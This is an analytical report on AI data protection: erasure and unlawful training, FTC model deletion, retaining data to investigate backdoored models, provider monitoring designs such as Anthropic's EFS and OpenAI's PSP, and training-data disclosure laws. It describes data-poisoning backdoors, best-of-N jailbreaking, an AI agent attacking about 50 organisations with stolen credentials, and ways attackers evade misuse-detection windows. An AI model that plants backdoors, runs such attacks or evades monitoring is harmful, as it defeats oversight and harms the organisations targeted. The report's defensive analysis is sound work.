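Developers usually build a filter from a list of people who have asked not to appear, which creates a new and sensitive file. CNIL prefers a general rule that masks private individuals' details in all replies, partly because an attacker may notice when a model avoids a particular name and infer that the person objected. A general rule would also protect people who never made a request, but it would sometimes block harmless answers.

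### If the training was unlawful

Regulators can act even if no individual has requested erasure. The EDPB lists measures they may take against a developer that trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and deletion of part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model.

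What this means for later use of the model depends on who uses it and what the model still contains:

- **The same developer uses a model that still contains personal data.** A deletion order would also stop the developer from using that data later. Even without an order, if the developer relies on legitimate interest, its unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, for instance because people would not expect the later use.
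- **Another company uses such a model.** It needs its own lawful basis, and the greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thoroughly it should check the model's origins. Filters that it cannot remove may count in its favour.
- **The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it.** The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect data that users later enter. Regulators can still punish the training itself.

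The last rule follows from the definition of personal data, but it allows a developer to keep the commercial benefit of data it had no right to use. It also encourages developers to remove personal data from their models, which protects people better than a fine would. Some countries are stricter. The EDPB notes that Italian law forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

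### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to give up what they built with wrongly obtained data, as well as the data itself. This remedy is often called algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data. Orders against Everalbum, which had 90 days to comply, and WW International followed. According to CyberScoop, the FTC also sought the remedy against an education technology company that had collected young pupils' data.

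This remedy avoids the technical problem of unlearning, because nobody has to find a child's data in a model that no longer exists. It also hurts a company more than losing a dataset does. But these companies had models for narrow tasks. Destroying a frontier model that millions of people use because of a small part of its training data would be much harder to justify.

The legal basis for these orders is also less secure than the list of cases suggests. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that most FTC cases end in settlements, in which the agency can get remedies that a court might not grant. The orders are therefore weak evidence of what a company that refused to settle would have to destroy.

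The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. On the same day, 30 March, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that did not require deletion. OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014, against its own privacy policy. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

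Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. It certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The company did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside it knows whether other models derived from them still exist. Clarifai had by then held the photos for nearly 12 years, so the deletion prevented future use but did not undo whatever the models had already done.

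### Poisoned models and the evidence investigators need

Deletion causes a different problem for security teams. Suppose a customer finds a phrase in October that makes a model released in March write insecure code, and the developer suspects somebody poisoned the training data. Investigators would search the exact training corpus for the phrase, trace the documents containing it to their source, and check which other models learned from that source. They would test saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared. They might also retrain a small model with and without the suspicious documents.

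All of this requires old data and old models, which erasure removes. A checkpoint saved after the model learned from the biopsy letter may contain traces of the letter, so deleting the letter completely means deleting or replacing that checkpoint too.

Individual erasure requests probably do little damage to such an investigation. Suppose an attacker planted 250 documents, which was enough to poison the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the developer has since deleted 1% of its corpus at random. Investigators would lose two or three of the planted documents and could still find the rest. The danger is greater when a developer deletes a whole dataset because its retention period has ended or a regulator has ordered the deletion. An attacker could also put a real person's details in every poisoned page and have that person request erasure after the training run. The developer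 may refuse a manifestly unfounded request, but it would first have to recognise that the request was part of an attack.

Retraining a model to remove one person's data also requires an archive of everyone else's. A developer that deletes its corpus after training cannot retrain the model without the brother's letter, because it no longer has the other documents.

One compromise is a sealed archive. The developer moves old datasets and checkpoints to encrypted offline storage, lets investigators open it only with two people's approval, logs each use, and destroys the contents on a fixed date. This preserves nearly all the evidence and reduces the risk of theft, although it keeps all the sensitive material in one place.

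Legally, however, storing personal data in a sealed archive is still processing. The exceptions in Article 17 cover matters such as legal claims and scientific research, but not security. If someone objects, a developer could argue that protecting its systems is an overriding reason to keep the data, but this would not help if it had collected the data unlawfully. Even with a valid exception, it must still minimise the data, limit how long it keeps it and secure it. According to the law firm Matheson's summary of the EDPB's 2026 report on erasure, some controllers rightly refuse a request and then fail to do this. For the brother, the archive is acceptable only if the developer never trains on it again, and he has to take the developer's word for that unless an outside auditor checks the logs.

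Another compromise is to delete the text but keep its hash, source and collection date. If investigators later find a suspicious web page, they can calculate its hash and check whether the same page was in the corpus. But they cannot search the hashes for a newly discovered trigger phrase, and a page that has changed by even one character since the crawl will not match.

Keeping only a hash of the data may not count as deletion either. McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*, which covers the same EDPB report, says that controllers often replace or partly mask identifying details and wrongly treat this as erasure. Somebody who has the hash of a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possible numbers and find the match. A whole biopsy letter is too long to guess, but the hospital could hash its own copy and confirm that the letter was in the corpus. Adding a key to the calculation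 prevents both, as long as the key stays secret.

Abdullah X's system goes further by allowing training to be repeated without the deleted text. During the original run, it records the order of the documents by ID number, the random seeds and the other settings for each step. To delete a document, the developer replaces its text with a blank that has no effect on the weights. The blanks preserve the original order, which matters because a small test model ended up with different weights when X closed the gaps instead. With the blanks, replaying the run on a model with 2.8 billion parameters gave exactly the same weights as a separate run in which the system ignored the documents but had not deleted them.

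This would help investigators find the cause of a backdoor, since they could blank out suspicious documents and see whether the backdoor disappears. However, the replay cannot recreate a backdoor if the developer has already deleted the documents that caused it. The system works only if the developer set it up before training. X tested it only on single chips, and replaying the largest model took almost as long as the original run. X also warns that the list of ID numbers may reveal who was in the data, and suggests replacing the numbers with keyed codes.

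A sealed archive kept for a short, fixed period seems the best of these options for most of a corpus, because investigators rarely know in advance what they will need to search for. If a person has validly asked the developer to erase a record, the developer could delete its text from the archive too and keep only a keyed hash and the source. Investigators would lose a few documents, but the brother's letter would not stay in storage for an investigation that may never happen. Keeping the old checkpoints is harder to justify, because nobody can remove a single letter from them. The developer could keep them while the model is in use, when an investigation is most likely, and then destroy them.

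## Keeping user conversations to detect misuse

Developers also keep old records to catch people who misuse their models, and those records are their users' conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic began storing the text of business customers whom it had previously exempted. Its reasoning amounts to this argument:

1. Some attacks are visible only across many requests.
2. Finding these attacks requires a stored record of what users did.
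3. So the provider must store its users' conversations.

There is good evidence that some misuse is hard to detect from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Any single variation may look like clumsy phrasing. The use of stolen passwords and access keys is even harder to notice, because a thief's requests look much like the owner's until somebody compares them over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from an Anthropic threat report, in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations by handing tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

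Several questions together can point to an attacker when one question can't. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of question about login systems is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such question raises the odds to about 3 in 100,000, which is too low to act on. Twelve multiply the original odds by 3¹², or 531,441, making it about 84% likely that the account belongs to an attacker, if each question is independent evidence. But a security consultant might ask all twelve in an afternoon of honest work, so the real figure could be far lower.

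The second premise also holds, because software cannot compare today's request with last week's without a record of last week's. But that record need not contain whole conversations. In the example above, a company would need only the account, the time and a classifier's score for each request. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which it otherwise discards their text after processing it.

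Scores measure only what the classifier was checking for when the request arrived. If a developer learns of a new attack technique on the 20th of the month and wants to know who has used it since the 1st, it needs the text of the requests. Twelve scores alone also won't let a reviewer tell a consultant from a burglar. So there is a reasonable case for keeping some text for some time.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the premises don't show that the provider itself must keep the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the second half of 2026 building systems for business customers in which someone else keeps them.

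### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

Even before June, zero data retention had exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists them as they stood in early December 2026. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It may keep text for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. But a customer that used only the basic service and triggered no flags could expect its prompts to disappear after each reply.

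Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. It called them Covered Models and required every prompt and reply to be stored for 30 days, on its own platform and on the cloud services that resell its models. A company with a ZDR agreement could turn on storage in one workspace and keep the old terms elsewhere. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company later applied the rule to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (31 August) and to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). Older models kept their previous terms.

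Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had acknowledged in a report that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and many regulated customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the text. The announcement said some recent frontier models came with a requirement to let the provider retain sensitive content, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) linked this description to Anthropic. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует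 ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. This exemption fits poorly with the June argument, because Anthropic could not have exempted some of its largest customers for months if detection had strictly required 30 days of text from everybody. Anthropic could fairly reply that known banks are less likely to be attackers and that its real-time classifiers still checked each request, but then the need for storage depends on who the customer is.

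EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Metz reports that customers must still keep prompts and replies for 30 days, but may keep them in their own cloud accounts. CX Today's September headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is therefore misleading.

### What the customers objected to

CX Today also reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This confuses the protection of personal data with commercial confidentiality. A bank's merger plan may be worth billions and contain almost no personal data. The GDPR does not forbid a company from storing personal data for 30 days if it has a lawful basis and a good enough reason. American health privacy rules don't require instant deletion either. Anthropic's arrangement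 for customers that handle medical records relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and the company presents it as an alternative to zero data retention.

The objections customers raised with Anthropic were mostly about confidentiality. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, written after talks with more than 100 of them, lists privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports as material that only certain people may see. Of these, only drug-safety reports are mainly about individuals, though legal files also mention many. Customers also complained about administrative work, because a firm that adds a company to the list of those it trusts with data has to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. Makers of coding tools worried about their customers' source code.

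According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), customers did not object to having their conversations reviewed, but they didn't want Anthropic's employees to read them. Banks, for example, already monitor their own staff for insider threats.

Companies pressed for the change in terms to protect their secrets, and the people mentioned in their files benefited by accident. A patient's biopsy letter is safer from outside readers if a hospital clerk pastes it into Claude under EFS than if the patient's sister does so from her own account, because hospitals can threaten to take their business elsewhere.

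### How the designs compare

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule (June 2026) | OpenAI's PSP (previewed August 2026) | Anthropic's EFS (public beta, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic's systems, or the cloud provider's on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform | The customer's own storage; OpenAI was also developing a version on its own servers | The customer's own cloud account |
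| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who reads flagged text | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer |
| What the AI company learns | Potentially everything | The category and severity of the alert | An alert with metadata, plus whatever the customer reports back |
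| Exceptions | Flagged text and legal duties | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Legal duties, and possibly flagged text |

The two customer-held designs are similar. Under EFS, the monitoring software produces a Safety Case when it finds a suspicious pattern. The Safety Case includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security team looks up those transcripts, decides what happened and reports to Anthropic.

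OpenAI keeps more of the decision for itself. It uses the alert to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant text. The alert contains very little information. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, it would be one of 100 possible messages, which is less than seven bits. Even so, a leaked alert that linked a vaccine company's name to "biological weapons, high severity" could do harm.

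OpenAI's terms also give less certainty than the announcement suggests. Under its developer documentation, customers who combine ZDR with PSP must set up storage they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR.

#### How software reads text that the company cannot

Both companies say that their staff cannot see the stored text, but their software must decrypt it to compare requests. With customer-controlled keys, the customer usually keeps the key in its cloud provider's key service and gives a particular program permission to use it. The customer can see each use in a log and can withdraw the permission, but while the permission lasts, the customer depends on the program doing only what the company promised.

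How separate the data is from Anthropic therefore depends on who runs the program. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages, Pogorelec reports, the cloud provider operates the EFS monitoring and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Customers who use Anthropic directly have less separation because their text passes through Anthropic's systems, which send it to the customer's storage and promptly delete the temporary copies.

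OpenAI planned to publish the technical details of PSP in a white paper in September. Its announcement doesn't explain how a customer could check that the scanning program sends out only the alert. Neither that announcement nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS explains what happens if a customer deletes its logs early or withdraws the key, which an attacker who had taken over the customer's cloud account might try to do.

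Confidential computing could address part of this, since attestation would let the customer check which program was running before releasing the key. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because attestation identifies one exact program, so customers need a new reason to trust the detector every time the developer improves it.

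On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference, which would extend the same protection to the model's own processing and hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model answered them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only a small group of business customers has it and that OpenAI has given no date for a general release. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of such systems still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself. The monitoring is the weak point here, because it is designed to send information out of the protected area.

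#### False alarms

Neither announcement gives an error rate for detecting patterns across requests, though that rate largely determines how much private text reviewers will read. Suppose attackers control ten of a provider's million business accounts, and a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent accounts. Reviewers would get about 1,010 alerts, and because misuse is rare, roughly 99% of the alerts would concern customers who had done nothing wrong.

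Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives from the newest cybersecurity safeguards, which block individual requests. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Anthropic now lets people use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, and requests that used to count as false positives are now permitted. The change helped security researchers, but it makes the 60% figure weak evidence of how well the safeguards distinguish them from criminals.

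After a false alarm under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers read an innocent customer's text. Under EFS, the customer's own staff read it, which is better for trade secrets. But an employee whose flagged conversation was about a workplace grievance or an illness might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read it, rather than a colleague in the security department.

*API and data retention*, which sets out Anthropic's general terms, says that Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR. Pogorelec reports that under EFS, Anthropic keeps no copy once text has reached the customer's storage. Both can be true if the two-year period applies only to text that the real-time classifiers catch before the transfer. The terms don't make this clear, so a bank's lawyers would want the contract to specify it.

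#### Who pays

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, a cost Anthropic expects to be "immaterial". That is plausible, because text takes up little space. If a hospital's staff send 10,000 requests a day, and each request and its reply together average 20 kilobytes, 30 days of text comes to six gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to store. Agents that read whole code libraries produce far more text, but storing even a thousand times as much would cost a large company little.

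Staff cost more. If the system raised five alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, the hospital would need someone for two and a half hours every day, including weekends. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it.

Under EFS, customers also cannot start new batch jobs or use Anthropic's hosted agent service, because both require Anthropic to store data.

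### Consumer accounts

People with personal accounts have none of these options. ZDR never applied to consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. PSP does not cover them either. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for consumers because the company was already storing their chats. The table combines current terms with Google's automatic-deletion settings and Anthropic's five-year retention period, both from the companies' 2025 terms.

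| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years in training systems if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 |
| Longer storage | Where OpenAI needs the data to deal with fraud and abuse | Flagged text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Chats that people have reviewed, up to 3 years |
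| Training | On unless the user switches it off | The user selects a setting | On while the user's activity history is on |

According to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for paid Plus and Pro accounts as well as free ones.

Training and misuse detection are separate purposes, so opting out of training doesn't stop the monitoring. Even if a user also deletes every chat, the provider can still keep a flagged conversation, and the user usually won't know it was kept.

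The question is whether consumers could have something like the business designs. EFS would not transfer well. It relies on an organisation in which the person reviewing an alert is different from the person who caused it. If Anthropic sent alerts about a home user to that same user, the system would help people whose passwords somebody had stolen, but an attacker would merely learn that it was time to open a new account. (Identity checks might prevent that, at a price in privacy.)

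OpenAI's design would transfer better because OpenAI acts on the alert itself. A consumer's chat history could be kept in encrypted storage that only the scanning program and the user could open. OpenAI would see the category and severity of an alert, suspend the account if necessary, and read the text only if the user appealed. Innocent users who were suspended would have to give up their privacy to get their accounts back, which is unpleasant, but fewer innocent people would have strangers reading their chats than now. The main obstacles seem to be cost and a lack of will. The head of OpenAI's Private Inference project has described the current test as a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone", without saying when consumers might get it.

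A serious objection to this is that some of the people it is most important to notice are dangerous to others or themselves, and a category and a severity may not be enough to identify them.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after its automated tools and human investigators identified it for chats about violence. Staff considered telling the police, but OpenAI decided against it because the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

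Canadian politicians argued that a report might have prevented the killings. OpenAI argued in its defence that contacting the police too readily also does harm, since officers may turn up unannounced at the home of a young person who was writing fiction or venting. Later that month the company told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. It had also discovered that the attacker opened a second account after the ban.

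OpenAI had stored the conversations, found the relevant ones and had people read them, so the failure did not come from a lack of data. The dispute was over what OpenAI decided next, so the case is weak evidence for keeping everybody's chats longer. It is better evidence for keeping flagged chats, because OpenAI gave the police information about the account in February, eight months after banning it, and could not have done so from logs deleted after 30 days.

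It also shows a drawback of the customer-held designs. Under PSP, OpenAI's staff would have received an alert about violence and could have closed the account, but they would have had no chats to read when deciding whether anybody was in danger. A company using PSP can read its own employee's chats and call the police, but only the provider could do that for a teenager with a personal account.

Lowering the threshold also has a serious drawback, because killings are rare even among users who write alarming chats. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year produce chats as alarming as this one, and one of those users goes on to kill. Reporting all of them would send the police to 9,999 people who would not have killed anyone. A company might still decide that this is right, particularly if officers can make discreet checks, such as whether the person has access to guns. But private companies are making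 this decision about policing using criteria they have not published.

### The New York Times order

Outsiders can also demand a provider's logs for reasons unrelated to safety. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced its articles. It argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting chats, including those that users had asked it to delete.

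On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise and Edu accounts or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but it had to comply until 26 September 2025. During that time, when a covered user deleted a chat, even one about a divorce or an illness, it disappeared from view, but OpenAI kept it in a separate store for lawyers.

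The case later compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, which doesn't always hide who wrote them.

Legal exceptions can thus override a stated retention period. Every developer's terms allow for legal obligations, but few users would guess that this exception could suspend deletion for the whole service because of a dispute between two companies. ZDR customers were safe because there was nothing to preserve. This is the strongest practical argument for storing less text, since even good security measures don't protect stored text from a valid court order.

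If a bank holds its own logs under EFS, litigants would have to seek them from the bank rather than the AI provider, and the bank has a reason to protect them. If OpenAI stored encrypted text and only the customer had the key, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the files, but they would be unreadable.

### Whether 30 days is longer than necessary

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose of the processing requires, so it matters whose purpose the 30-day rule serves. Anthropic is normally only the processor of what a business customer's staff type. But if it requires storage to detect misuse of its own models, it is probably a controller for that purpose and has to justify the retention period itself, most likely on the basis of legitimate interest.

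Anthropic has argued for storing data over "a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security points out, not for 30 days in particular. It also hasn't said how many days of traffic its monitoring software examines together. If the software compares only the last ten days, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep data for the other twenty.

The company probably has evidence of how long past attacks took to become visible, which could settle much of this. Suppose that of 200 confirmed campaigns, 150 were recognisable within a week, 190 within two weeks and all 200 within 30 days. The final 16 days would account for 5% of the detections and more than half of the stored text. If the ten late cases were minor fraud, two weeks would be enough, but if one was an attempt to make a biological weapon, 30 days would be easy to defend.

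Such figures miss slow attacks, because a 30-day log cannot reveal an attack that takes 60 days. They could justify a shorter period but could not prove that 30 days is enough. An attacker who knows the length of the scanning window can also spread the work over a longer time, so Anthropic has a security reason not to publish it. This conflicts with the GDPR's requirement that a controller be able to show why it needs the data, though the company could show the figures to a regulator in confidence.

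A staged rule would fit the storage limitation principle better. The provider could keep full text for two weeks and then replace it with scores and fingerprints, which are enough to connect a new alert with older activity. The provider would lose the ability to search old text for newly discovered techniques, but only for the second half of the month. This would improve on a rule that *Covered Models* describes as a 30-day minimum, since storage limitation is about setting a maximum.

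Keeping flagged text for longer is easier to defend when a reviewer has confirmed the misuse, as the Canadian case suggests, but it is hard to defend for false alarms. If most flags are mistaken, keeping all flagged text for up to two years mainly preserves innocent people's conversations that looked suspicious. The natural remedy is to delete text as soon as a reviewer clears it and to set a short limit for flagged text that no one has reviewed.

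EFS weakens the case for the original rule. Under data protection law, it matters whether a less intrusive method would work equally well, and Anthropic describes EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with state-of-the-art detection. Anthropic can still argue that customer review needs a customer with a security team and a known identity. That argument is convincing for a new three-person start-up, but less so for a medium-sized clinic that is willing to host its own logs and is waiting for an invitation to use EFS.

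EFS does not shorten the storage period, however. If the hospital's clerk pastes in the biopsy letter, a copy stays in the hospital's cloud account for 30 days, whereas under the old ZDR terms it would have been deleted after the reply. This does the brother little harm, since the hospital already has the original. An opposing party in a lawsuit, whose medical history a law firm's associate has summarised with Claude, might mind more. The law firm did not choose the 30-day period, but it now has most of the duty to justify it to that person.

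## Publishing what a model was trained on

People can object to training or ask for deletion only if they know a developer has their data, and most don't. Governance rules therefore require developers to disclose what they train on. Copyright holders and safety researchers also want this information.

Security and trade-secret rules favour keeping details of training data secret. Under California and US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. Publishing it ends the protection permanently. Security controls can also be used in court as evidence that the owner tried to keep the information secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cites its confidentiality agreements, secure storage and time-limited access to support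 its claim that details of its datasets are trade secrets.

### Three duties to disclose

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish a description of their training data as a whole, while the GDPR gives individuals a right to ask about their own data.

| | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 | GDPR, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Any controller |
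| In force since | August 2025; models already on the market have until August 2027 | January 2026, for systems released since 2022 | May 2018 |
| Exemptions | None for open models | Systems solely for security or for flying aircraft; national security systems offered only to federal bodies | Unfounded or excessive requests; people the company cannot identify |
| Enforcement | AI Office, since August 2026; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | State lawsuits under the Unfair Competition Law | National authorities and courts; fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |

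The EU summary must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. The provider gives general information about itself and the model, lists its data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data, and explains how it respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content. For scraped pages, the provider lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, or a shorter list if it is a small firm. A blog with 40 posts would rarely appear there, so the list is more useful to a newspaper than to a private person.

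Providers were slow to comply. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came out after the duty took effect, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards. By 12 January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries, none from a major developer. The number rose as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, appeared on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained the power to fine. By early December the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The count of 46 is preliminary because one summary can cover several versions of a model.

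The group grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. The small French developer Pleias has an A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. In August no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Many said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions. According to the tracker, the AI Office is investigating.

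AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers 12 topics. In the current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, these include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected and first used them. The law does not define "high-level" or exempt small companies. Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law has no provisions on trade secrets.

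Article 14 of the GDPR requires companies to tell people, without being asked, that they hold personal data about them obtained from other sources. The EDPB's draft on scraping lets developers of very large corpora publish a general notice instead, so most people have to make a request under Article 15. They can ask whether a company is processing their data and, if it is, get a copy and be told the purposes, the planned retention period and any available information about the source. The company normally has a month to reply. It may withhold information if disclosing it would harm others' rights, including trade secrets, but it cannot refuse the whole request on this ground.

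As with an erasure request, the brother in the biopsy case would probably have to supply the letter, giving a company his diagnosis to find out whether the company already has it.

Researchers tested a similar right under California's privacy law by requesting their own data from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft (UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, 2024). None of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The companies may answer differently now, but a right of access is of little use if they can reply without answering the question.

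### What OpenAI's California statement reveals

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its disclosure under AB 2013, covers all of the company's systems in about 250 words.

| Topic | What OpenAI discloses | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners' data, material from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Any website, dataset or partner, or the share from each source |
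| Size | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | Whether that means two trillion or 900 trillion |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected | Whose works, and under what licence |
| Personal information | Some data may include it, despite steps to reduce it | What kind, how much, and from where |
| Dates | Collection since about 2018; first use in 2021 | The dates for any particular model |

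A ChatGPT user can learn that OpenAI trains on users' content and offers an opt-out, but an illustrator or the brother can learn only that OpenAI might have used their material. The 2021 date is puzzling, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The date may refer only to the systems the law covers, but the statement does not explain this.

The answer about personal information also covers less than it seems to, because AB 2013 borrows its definition from California's privacy law, which excludes most publicly available information. A developer could train on millions of web pages about named people and still correctly say that its data contains little personal information under that definition. The public learned more about the sources of two older OpenAI models from the Canadian inquiry.

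### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In January it asked the court to block the law while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims:

- **Property.** The government may not take private property for public use without compensation. xAI argues that its trade secrets are property and that forced publication destroys their value.
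- **Speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI argues that California is compelling it to describe its models, in an attempt to influence what they produce.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or how general a "high-level" summary may be, so xAI says it cannot know when it has disclosed enough.

California replied that the law requires disclosure of factual, commercial information but not trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

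Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. On whether the law was too vague, he pointed to its list of topics and observed that xAI's complaint used the word "dataset" with ease, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

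The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this test once both sides had produced evidence, but that was not enough for an injunction.

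xAI appealed, and the outcome may depend on which test the appeal court chooses. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California and its supporters want a more lenient test for factual disclosures about products. A ruling for strict scrutiny could also endanger SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish their safety measures, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

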